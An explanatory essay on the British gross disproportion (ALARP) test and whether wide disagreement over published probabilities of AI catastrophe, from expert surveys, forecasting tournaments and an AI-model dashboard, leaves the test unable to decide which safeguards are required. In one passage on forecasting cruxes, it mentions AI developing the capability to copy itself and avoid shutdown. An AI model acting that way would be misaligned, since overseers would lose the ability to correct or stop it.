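# Does disagreement over the probability of AI catastrophe make the gross disproportion test undecidable?

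## The gross disproportion test and the numbers it needs

The gross disproportion test is a rule of British health and safety law that requires whoever creates a risk to adopt every practicable safeguard against it, except those whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove. The rule comes from a 1949 coal-mining case, and regulators now apply it to nuclear power stations, chemical works and pipelines.

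To apply the test to a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI), an assessor needs to know how probable the catastrophe is. Published estimates range from a fraction of a percent to well over half, so an assessor free to choose among them might justify almost any decision. How serious this problem is depends on where the probability is used in the test and what other inputs are used with it.

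### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large mass of material fell from its side and killed him. The wall was hard fireclay, and the mine's owner, the National Coal Board, had not lined it or propped it with timber. The material fell because a fossilised tree had formed a "glassy slant", a slippery surface that does not bind to the material beside it.

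The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a note on the judgment by the legal charity CASCAIDr, an owner could escape civil liability by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid or prevent the breach. The Board argued that the walls had been strong and firm, and that if the road in this case needed supports then so did every road in every mine, which would be too expensive. The Court of Appeal rejected the comparison because only the roads that needed support had to have it, and the Board had never weighed the risk against the cost of removing it.

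Lord Justice Asquith set out the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in a passage that British regulators still quote. The owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The defence succeeds if the owner can show a "gross disproportion" between them, meaning that the risk is very small compared with the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner must make this computation before the accident, so the owner has to forecast the risk and cannot wait for a record of deaths.

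### ALARP and "so far as is reasonably practicable"

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the main British statute on the subject, uses the same phrase in its general duties. Employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which lawyers shorten to SFAIRP. Engineers and risk specialists more often speak of keeping a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, treats the two terms as interchangeable except in formal legal documents.

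Under ALARP, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, the duty-holder (the employer or owner on whom the duty falls) must adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if its costs outweigh its benefits, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

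Few real decisions are that extreme, and most don't require a calculation, because HSE expects duty-holders to follow established good practice where it exists. Duty-holders use the calculation mainly for high hazards, complex plant and new technology.

### The test as an inequality

Andy Rushton, an HSE inspector, put the test into arithmetic for a meeting of pipeline operators. His slides, Rushton (2006), in *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis*, divide the sacrifice by the quantum of risk and ask whether the result exceeds a "disproportion factor". Written out in full, the rule is that the duty-holder must adopt a safeguard unless

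**C > F × V × N × p × r**

where

- C is the cost of the safeguard;
- F is the disproportion factor, the number of times cost may exceed benefit before the excess counts as gross;
- V is the value of preventing a fatality, the sum of money the analysis assigns to one statistical death avoided;
- N is the number of deaths if the accident or catastrophe happens;
- p is the baseline probability, the chance of the event over a stated period without the safeguard;
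- r is the relative risk reduction, the share of that probability which the safeguard removes.

On the right-hand side, multiplying p by r gives the absolute risk reduction, the amount by which the safeguard lowers the probability of catastrophe. Multiplying this by N gives the expected number of deaths avoided, and multiplying by V gives the benefit in money. Multiplying the benefit by F gives the largest cost the duty-holder can be required to bear.

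Rushton's example uses a hazard with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year at a plant with a life of 20 years, so p is about 0.002 over that life. An accident would kill two people, and the measure would eliminate the hazard, so r is 1. The expected number of deaths avoided is 0.004. With V at £1.3 million, the figure Rushton used in 2006, the benefit is about £5,000, and a disproportion factor of 10 raises the spending limit to about £50,000 over the plant's life.

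Rushton includes installation, operation, training and maintenance in the cost C, along with lost production and other business losses from a shutdown, but only where they fall on the duty-holder. Any savings from the measure reduce C, and the duty-holder may not inflate it by pricing a needlessly expensive version of the measure.

Timing also matters, though the inequality leaves it out. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE discounts future costs at the Treasury's rate of 3.5% a year but future health and safety benefits at an effective 1.5%, reasoning that people value safety more as they grow richer. At those rates, £1 million of cost 30 years away counts for about £360,000 today, and £1 million of safety benefit for about £640,000.

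### The value of preventing a fatality

V is the sum the analysis credits for preventing one statistical death, not the price of a particular person's life. A measure prevents one statistical death if, for example, it spares each of 1,000 workers a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The current figure in HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* is £2,264,000 per fatal injury in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost (loss of life and of quality of life) and £570,000 is the financial cost, which includes lost output, health care, insurance and legal administration.

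The figure depends on the kind of death and the purpose of the analysis. Rushton doubled the 2006 value for deaths from cancer, and HSE advises users to consider whether its categories suit the harm they are studying. HSE derived the present figure from the costs of workplace injuries, so an analyst who multiplies it by the deaths in a global catastrophe is using it far outside its original setting. Even so, V is one of the steadier quantities in the inequality. Today's value is about 1.7 times the one Rushton used twenty years ago, partly because of inflation, while the highest published probabilities of AI catastrophe are more than a hundred times the lowest.

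### The disproportion factor

No statute fixes F, and HSE reports that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account in setting it. HSE has no algorithm for it either and leaves the judgement to each case. What HSE does have is a set of rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors took as their starting point a submission HSE had made to the 1987 inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast:

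| Who bears the risk | Disproportion factor |
|---|---|
| Workers | up to 3 |
| Members of the public, low risk | 2 |
| Members of the public, high risk | 10 |

HSE's inspectors of other hazardous installations use similar figures. Rushton, who worked among them, told the pipeline operators that the factor is rarely above about 30.

The factors of 2 and 10 differ because HSE allows costs to exceed a given benefit by more when the risk is higher. It asks duty-holders to consider both the risk to each individual and the scale of a major accident. Under its framework for tolerable risk, an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, and high factors are appropriate for risks near that limit. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

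Under this principle, a higher p raises the benefit of a safeguard and may also raise F. Suppose new evidence raises the estimated probability of an accident tenfold and moves the public's risk from low to high. The benefit of a given safeguard grows tenfold, F rises from 2 to 10, and the most that the duty-holder can be required to spend grows fiftyfold. A dispute about p can therefore produce a proportionally larger dispute about spending.

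Economists have questioned whether F should exceed 1. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, commissioned the consultancy NERA to review its economic impact. In *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation*, Radov, Spackman and Koenig (2016) saw two respectable reasons for a factor above 1. Monetary estimates leave out some real harms, such as the effect of a major accident on future energy policy, and it is reasonable to give safety extra weight when a risk is close to the intolerable limit. But they thought a multiplier on the monetised figures risked looking arbitrary. They also thought that applying even a factor of 2 to well-understood, extremely low risks would not count as good practice in other public services, especially where the same public money could save lives elsewhere.

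Radov and colleagues also found that few people in the field understood the factors of 2 to 10, perhaps because ONR rarely expresses costs and benefits in money. These factors are better treated as a regulator's working convention than as part of the law.

### A small worked example

Take a factory where, over the life of the plant, there is a 10% chance that an accident will kill one person. A £1 million measure would remove that chance entirely. With V rounded to £2 million, the benefit is

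£2 million × 1 × 0.10 × 1 = £200,000,

and the measure costs five times its benefit. If the person at risk is a worker and F is 3, the ceiling is £600,000 and the factory may leave the measure out. If the risk is a high one to the public and F is 10, the ceiling is £2 million and the factory must install it. Using HSE's exact figure for V lowers the ratio of cost to benefit from 5 to about 4.4, which changes neither verdict.

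The probability affects the result more. If the chance of the accident were 1%, the measure would cost fifty times its benefit, which is above the top of Rushton's range. At 50%, the cost and benefit would be equal, and the factory would have to install the measure under any of HSE's factors.

### The dispute over "gross"

The word "gross" is also under challenge. In *Baker v Quantum*, which reached the UK's highest court in 2011, one of the judges called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) cites that remark in support of reform. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had an interest in the outcome because it had proposed a replacement test to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which recommended a substantively identical one in November 2025.

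The taskforce wanted assessors to decide what is proportionate by considering several factors together. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) lists them: the nature of the hazard, the likelihood and scale of the impact, the cost, time and difficulty of the measure, relevant policy guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. The barristers expected the change, if enacted, to have consequences well beyond the nuclear industry.

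The UK government made a narrower commitment in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March. It promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers and to finalise any changes before the end of 2026. In September, World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) described the wider programme as still in progress, with completion due by the end of 2027. A looser test would probably reduce F, since the excess would no longer have to be gross. Applying it would still require p, because likelihood remains on the taskforce's list.

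### Why ALARP has entered the debate on AI

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, must decide whether to train and release models that might cause large-scale harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observed that these companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, and looked to older hazardous industries for ways to set them. ALARP is one of the criteria they list. Part of its appeal is that it can require a further safeguard before anyone agrees on a single acceptable level of risk.

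It is not settled whether the law requires AI developers to apply the test to catastrophic risk. The 1974 Act is general, and ONR describes the Act's duties as extending to employees and everyone else, so an AI company operating in Britain has the ordinary obligations of an employer. But those obligations may not cover a worldwide catastrophe caused by one of its models, so for that kind of risk ALARP is currently a standard borrowed from other industries.

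## How far apart the published probabilities are, and why

An assessor looking for a value of p, the baseline probability in the inequality above, will find figures from one in a million to near certainty. Many of these figures describe different catastrophes, or the same catastrophe over different periods, so only part of the range reflects disagreement about a single event. To tell how much, the assessor has to know who gave each estimate, when, and about what.

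### The estimates of 2026

Some of the most detailed recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. In the panel's ninth survey round, in May and June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median expert's answers as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

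The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports the panel's answers under two scenarios. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert's figures are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first.

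In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models forecast the same kind of catastrophe. It uses four of the highest-scoring models on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family, and publishes their median forecast. On 10 September the median was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 5, to 7.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

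People who work on preventing such catastrophes give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. The estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with half of them between 14% and 50%.

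*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, who answered in rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 kinds of AI risk, from fraud to weapons, would be over the five years to 2030. Assuming that organisations and governments add no new precautions, the average probability they gave for a "catastrophic" outcome was 10% or more for 18 of the 24, and the highest was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms.

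Individuals usually give their numbers with less explanation. Scribner (2026) collected several in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Elon Musk about 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said 10% to 20% but described all such figures as gut feeling. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, offers no number but thinks a nuclear holocaust is much more likely.

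In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reports that his estimate covers the next decade. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, he considered the current risk low and was speaking of a future without proper safeguards.

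### The surveys and tournaments of 2022 and 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers was conducted in October 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, and the mean was 9%. On three more direct questions about extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, the medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

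A year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had tested whether argument would bring such estimates closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 of them experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. They made forecasts, compared reasons in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 could not be scored in time to award prizes for accuracy, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. They also paid for persuasive reasoning.

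Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. For extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. Few participants changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the gap between experts and superforecasters was wider on AI than on any other danger.

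The two groups were nevertheless closer on what to do. When Hadshar and the institute compared how participants would spend an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. AI ranked lower only when superforecasters divided a hypothetical $50 billion from scratch after the tournament and put it second to nuclear weapons.

### The adversarial collaboration

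In April and May 2023 the institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts, and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. They chose groups that disagreed strongly, so the gap shows how far apart two camps can be but is weak evidence of the typical distance between experts.

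Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the probability of an existential catastrophe before 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stays below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a probability of 25% and the median sceptic 0.10%. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, which still differ by a factor of about 170. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

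Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

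Both sides expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, the sceptics with a median probability of 90% and the concerned with 88%. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to far surpass humans in every domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced system, and how well society would respond to the danger. These disagreements reflected broader habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted demonstrations before accepting an argument with many theoretical steps, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

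Timing explains much of the gap. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group's median probability was 40% and the sceptics' 30% when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being. Many sceptics also considered their own low numbers worryingly high. One wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%.

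### Different events and dates

Several of the figures above differ because they are answers to different questions. The superforecasters' medians in the 2022 tournament show how large the resulting gap can be.

| Event caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

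The largest number in this table is about 21,000 times the smallest, yet all six come from the same group of people in the same tournament. If one assessor quoted 0.0001% to justify omitting a safeguard and another quoted 2.13% to require it, they would not be disagreeing about AI.

The choice of event also affects estimates at the milder end of the scale. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, some 30 times the same panel's 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity. On this smaller event, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts, at 70%. The Delphi study's percentages belong at this end of the scale, because a tenth of humanity is about 800 times its threshold of a million deaths, and an outcome could qualify without any deaths.

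Even one person's estimate can change meaning when others report it. Scribner gives Amodei's estimate as a 10% to 25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", whereas the Forecasting Research Institute describes his 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

In the gross disproportion test, some of the difference in probability between events cancels out if the assessor multiplies each probability by the number of deaths (N) for the same event. With the superforecasters' figures for 2100 and a world population of 8 billion, extinction at 0.38% gives about 30 million expected deaths, and the death of at least a tenth of humanity at 2.13% gives at least 17 million. The probabilities differ almost sixfold, but these two products differ by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the probability of the smaller catastrophe by the deaths from the larger one would wrongly give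 170 million.

Differences that come from forecasting to different dates can be resolved in a similar way. The LEAP experts' median rises about seventeenfold, from 0.3% by 2030 to 5% by 2100, simply because a longer period gives a catastrophe more time to happen. Assessing a safeguard that will protect people for five years requires the probability of catastrophe over those five years, whichever forecaster supplies it.

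### Different conditions, people and wording

Some estimates depend on an assumption about the future. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to assume that machines will outperform humans at every task, and Hubinger assumed inadequate safeguards. Such assumptions can have a large effect. The LEAP experts' figure for 2030 is more than twelve times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, and their figures for 2050 and 2100 are five times higher. Hadshar reports that, in a follow-up survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The AI experts in that survey raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous advanced AI would be and still give different overall probabilities, because they disagree about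 when it will arrive.

Experts do disagree about timing. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave widely differing dates for machines that outperform humans at every task, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The safety leaders at the 2026 summit gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of jobs. Part of the gap exists because automating 90% of jobs is an easier milestone than outperforming humans at every task, and part may come from AI progress between the two surveys.

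The way organisers choose participants also affects the result. People who think AI poses little danger seldom work on preventing AI catastrophe, and few of them will attend a summit on existential security. The 2022 tournament has a milder version of the same problem. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 42% of the tournament's experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts may still be right, since people may join a movement because its arguments are good, but the "experts" in one survey can be very different people from those in another.

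The effect of wording is harder to measure. When the institute asked members of the public about human extinction from all causes, answers given as odds were about a million times lower than answers given as percentages. The odds version also showed respondents examples of very unlikely events, which may have lowered their answers. A member of the institute's staff thought experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, because most experts had considered the subject before and superforecasters are used to small probabilities.

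Grace and colleagues found that wording affects researchers' answers too. Their respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks by 2047, but put the same chance for all occupations at 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. When the question was about extinction, changing the wording moved the median only between 5% and 10%. Wording therefore probably explains about a factor of two in researchers' estimates of catastrophe, far less than the choice of event or date.

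### Like-for-like estimates

Comparing the medians of four of the groups is fairer, because they answered almost the same question, whether AI will cause the death of at least a tenth of humanity by a given year.

| Group | Year asked | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
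| AIRO models | 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Highest divided by lowest | | 47 | 8 | 6 |

For 2050 and 2100, the medians lie within a factor of ten. For 2030 they differ almost fiftyfold, nearly all because of one old figure, the 0.01% from the 2022 superforecasters. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Every other 2030 entry is at least 0.3%. The two groups from 2026 differ by a factor of 1.6 for 2030, 3 for 2050 and 2.5 for 2100.

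The age of that figure cannot be the whole explanation, because the AI experts in the same tournament gave 0.35%. The ratio between those two groups falls from 35 for 2030 to about 6 for 2100. The adversarial collaboration found a similar pattern over a much longer period. People who differ greatly about the near future can differ less about the distant future if they disagree partly about when the danger will arrive. This is a problem for the gross disproportion test because a company choosing a safeguard for its next model needs a probability for the next few years, where the relative disagreement is greatest.

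The comparison has weaknesses. The same institute asked all four groups, which helps keep the questions alike, but any fault in its methods could affect every row. The AI models have probably learned from published human forecasts, so their agreement with people is weak evidence that either is right. The human samples are also small. For the tournament's median forecasts of extinction by 2100, Grace and colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% among superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% among AI experts. These intervals are wide and overlap, so the apparent eightfold gap between the medians of 0.38% and 3% could be much smaller or much larger in a bigger sample.

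The table also leaves out the most worried people, because their estimates concern other events. The safety leaders' 25% is for a permanent loss of human control, which need not kill anyone, so it cannot be compared with the LEAP experts' 5% without adjustment. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration are easier to include, because almost any catastrophe that met that study's definition would also kill a tenth of humanity. Their median for the event in the table could therefore hardly have been much below 20%. Adding them to the last column would raise the ratio from 6 to about 9.

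### How far individuals differ

Individual answers within each group differ much more than the group medians do. In the public data from the 2022 tournament, seven of the experts and superforecasters put the probability of extinction through AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the others, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, a ratio of roughly 400,000. Most of the AI experts gave answers spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. Their answers for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude.

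Estimates varied less within other groups. The safety leaders' highest answer was 19 times their lowest, and the four AI models' highest forecast for 2050 was five times their lowest. Of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed, 42% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%, while 38% gave them at least 10%.

The choice of people within a group can matter as much as the choice of group. In the tournament, the five AI experts who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts had a median of 0.5% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, compared with 5% for all the AI experts. Five people are too few to show that the lower figure is better, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

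Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe therefore span several orders of magnitude among individuals, but mostly not among groups. The superforecasters' 0.0001% and Yampolskiy's 99.99% differ by a factor of a million, but more than four of those six orders of magnitude can come from differences in the event and date being estimated, without any disagreement. When groups estimate the same event by the same date, their medians differ by about one order of magnitude for 2050 or 2100 and by somewhat less than two for 2030. Two camps chosen for their opposing views differ by about two. The gap reaches five orders of magnitude or more only between individuals, so an assessor has the most freedom when allowed to rely on any one expert.

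## The argument for undecidability, premise by premise

Calling the gross disproportion test "undecidable" for AI catastrophe could mean that no verdict exists, that a verdict exists but nobody knows it, or that the assessor can pick the verdict by picking the inputs. In the small worked example, the factory had to take the £1 million measure if the chance of an accident was 50%, but not if it was 1%. There would be no verdict if it made no sense to speak of the chance of an accident. There would be a verdict that nobody knew if one of the two figures was right but the factory had no records to show which. The owner could pick the verdict if one consultant said 1%, another said 50%, and the owner could choose which to hire.

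More evidence can reveal an unknown verdict, whereas stopping an owner from picking the consultant takes a rule about whose estimate counts. The spread of published probabilities is mainly a reason to fear that assessors will pick. In full, the argument runs:

1. The test needs a probability of catastrophe.
2. Published estimates are admissible as that probability.
3. The estimates differ by more than the disproportion factor can absorb.
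4. Nothing principled selects one estimate over another.
5. Real safeguards have costs at which the verdict changes with the estimate.

It follows that an assessor can require or excuse a real safeguard by choosing whom to cite. The conclusion needs all five premises, and some are much weaker than others.

### A $1 billion safeguard

Suppose an AI developer is considering a safeguard that costs $1 billion. The catastrophe would kill 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, and the safeguard would remove 0.001% of its probability, or one part in 100,000. The value of preventing a fatality is $10 million. These inputs are illustrative. They give a benefit of

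$10 million × 800 million × p × 0.00001 = $80 billion × p.

The ceiling on what the developer must spend is F times the benefit.

| Baseline probability (p) | Benefit | Ceiling if F = 2 | Ceiling if F = 10 | The $1 billion safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $80 million | $160 million | $800 million | not required |
| 1% | $800 million | $1.6 billion | $8 billion | required |
| 10% | $8 billion | $16 billion | $80 billion | required |

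The choice of probability, not the choice of factor, decides whether the developer must adopt the safeguard. At 0.1% the developer may leave it out even if F is 10, and at 1% the developer must adopt it even if F is only 2.

That result holds for these probabilities and for factors between 2 and 10. If p lay between 0.125% and 0.625%, the verdict would depend on the factor. Factors outside HSE's usual range could also change the verdict. With a factor of 30, the top of Rushton's range, the developer would have to adopt the safeguard even at 0.1%. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views for pipeline operators, has factors starting from just above 1. With a factor of 1, the developer could leave the safeguard out even at 1%, because the cost exceeds the $800 million benefit. Conventional cost-benefit analysis uses a factor of 1, and Jones-Lee and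 Aven (2011), in *ALARP—What does it really mean?*, set out to resolve its apparent conflict with the gross disproportion test.

The value of V matters too. HSE's figure is about a third of $10 million, and with it a developer facing a 1% probability of catastrophe would have to adopt the safeguard if F were 10 but not if F were 2.

### The contested cost band

The ceilings in the table range from $160 million to $80 billion. On every estimate, the developer would have to adopt the safeguard if it cost less than $160 million and could leave it out if it cost more than $80 billion. The range between these figures is the contested cost band, where the developer would have to adopt the safeguard on some estimates but not on others.

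The width of the band is the ratio of the extreme probabilities times the ratio of the extreme factors:

(10% ÷ 0.1%) × (10 ÷ 2) = 100 × 5 = 500.

V, N and r determine where the band lies but not its width, because each multiplies both ends equally. Doubling V, for example, would move the band to between $320 million and $160 billion.

The disagreements over the probability and the factor could in principle offset each other. If the person with the lowest probability used the highest factor, and the person with the highest probability used the lowest, their ceilings would be $800 million and $16 billion, only 20 times apart. But HSE raises the factor with the risk, which would tend to give the higher factor to the person with the higher probability. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, its guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, the minimum factor rises from 1 or 2 for risks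 close to broadly acceptable to 10 at the boundary of the unacceptable region.

Suppose the probabilities in the table cover 25 years and everyone on Earth is equally likely to be among the dead. If p is 0.1%, each person's risk of death is about 4 in a million a year, not far above the level HSE calls broadly acceptable, so an optimist would use a disproportion factor near 2. If p is 10%, the risk is about 4 in 10,000 a year, which is above HSE's limit for the public, so a pessimist would use a factor of at least 10 and might say that the developer should not run the risk at all. If the factor depends on the probability, the assessor has one choice to make instead of two, but raising p from 0.1% to 10% then raises the ceiling 500-fold instead of 100-fold.

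### Whether the test needs a probability

Asquith's test compares a risk with a sacrifice, and nobody can calculate that comparison without a probability. But HSE sometimes reaches a verdict without one. According to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's account of how it makes regulatory decisions, the severity of the consequences often matters more than their probability, especially where the risk is very uncertain. For example, HSE would refuse to license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, whatever the probability of an accident, because of a flaw in its design. Under certain conditions, its cooling water can turn to steam and speed up the nuclear reaction, which can then run away.

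HSE also allows an assessor to replace an unknown likelihood with a credible scenario. If scientists suspect that a chemical causes cancer, the assessor may assume that it does and apply very strict controls. The test still uses a probability, but one set by convention rather than estimated.

AI companies also mostly avoid the calculation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they usually define acceptable risk by capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger particular precautions. Many also consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, but they choose different baselines. If the baseline rises as other companies release more dangerous models, total risk can rise without any single release appearing to add much.

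A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to act, but not to judge whether a further safeguard is worth $1 billion. If there is no established good practice and no obvious design flaw, the developer needs a probability or a convention that takes its place. The first premise therefore holds for the calculation, but not for every decision under ALARP.

### Whether the estimates are good enough to use

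Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the most detailed case against using the estimates, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to the accident records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Physicists can use theory to estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics. This leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which people normally trust because the forecaster has a good record on other questions.

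Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record reveals almost nothing about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead.

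Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, which gives an unsure forecaster a reason to report the upper end of a range. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, so this part of their case can't establish whether the figures are too high or too low overall.

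Two writers made related criticisms after Hubinger's statement in September 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, thought even an accurate forecast might not help anyone decide. He recalled a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not consider whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. An AI developer with an accurate value of p would be in a similar position, because p doesn't show which safeguard would work.

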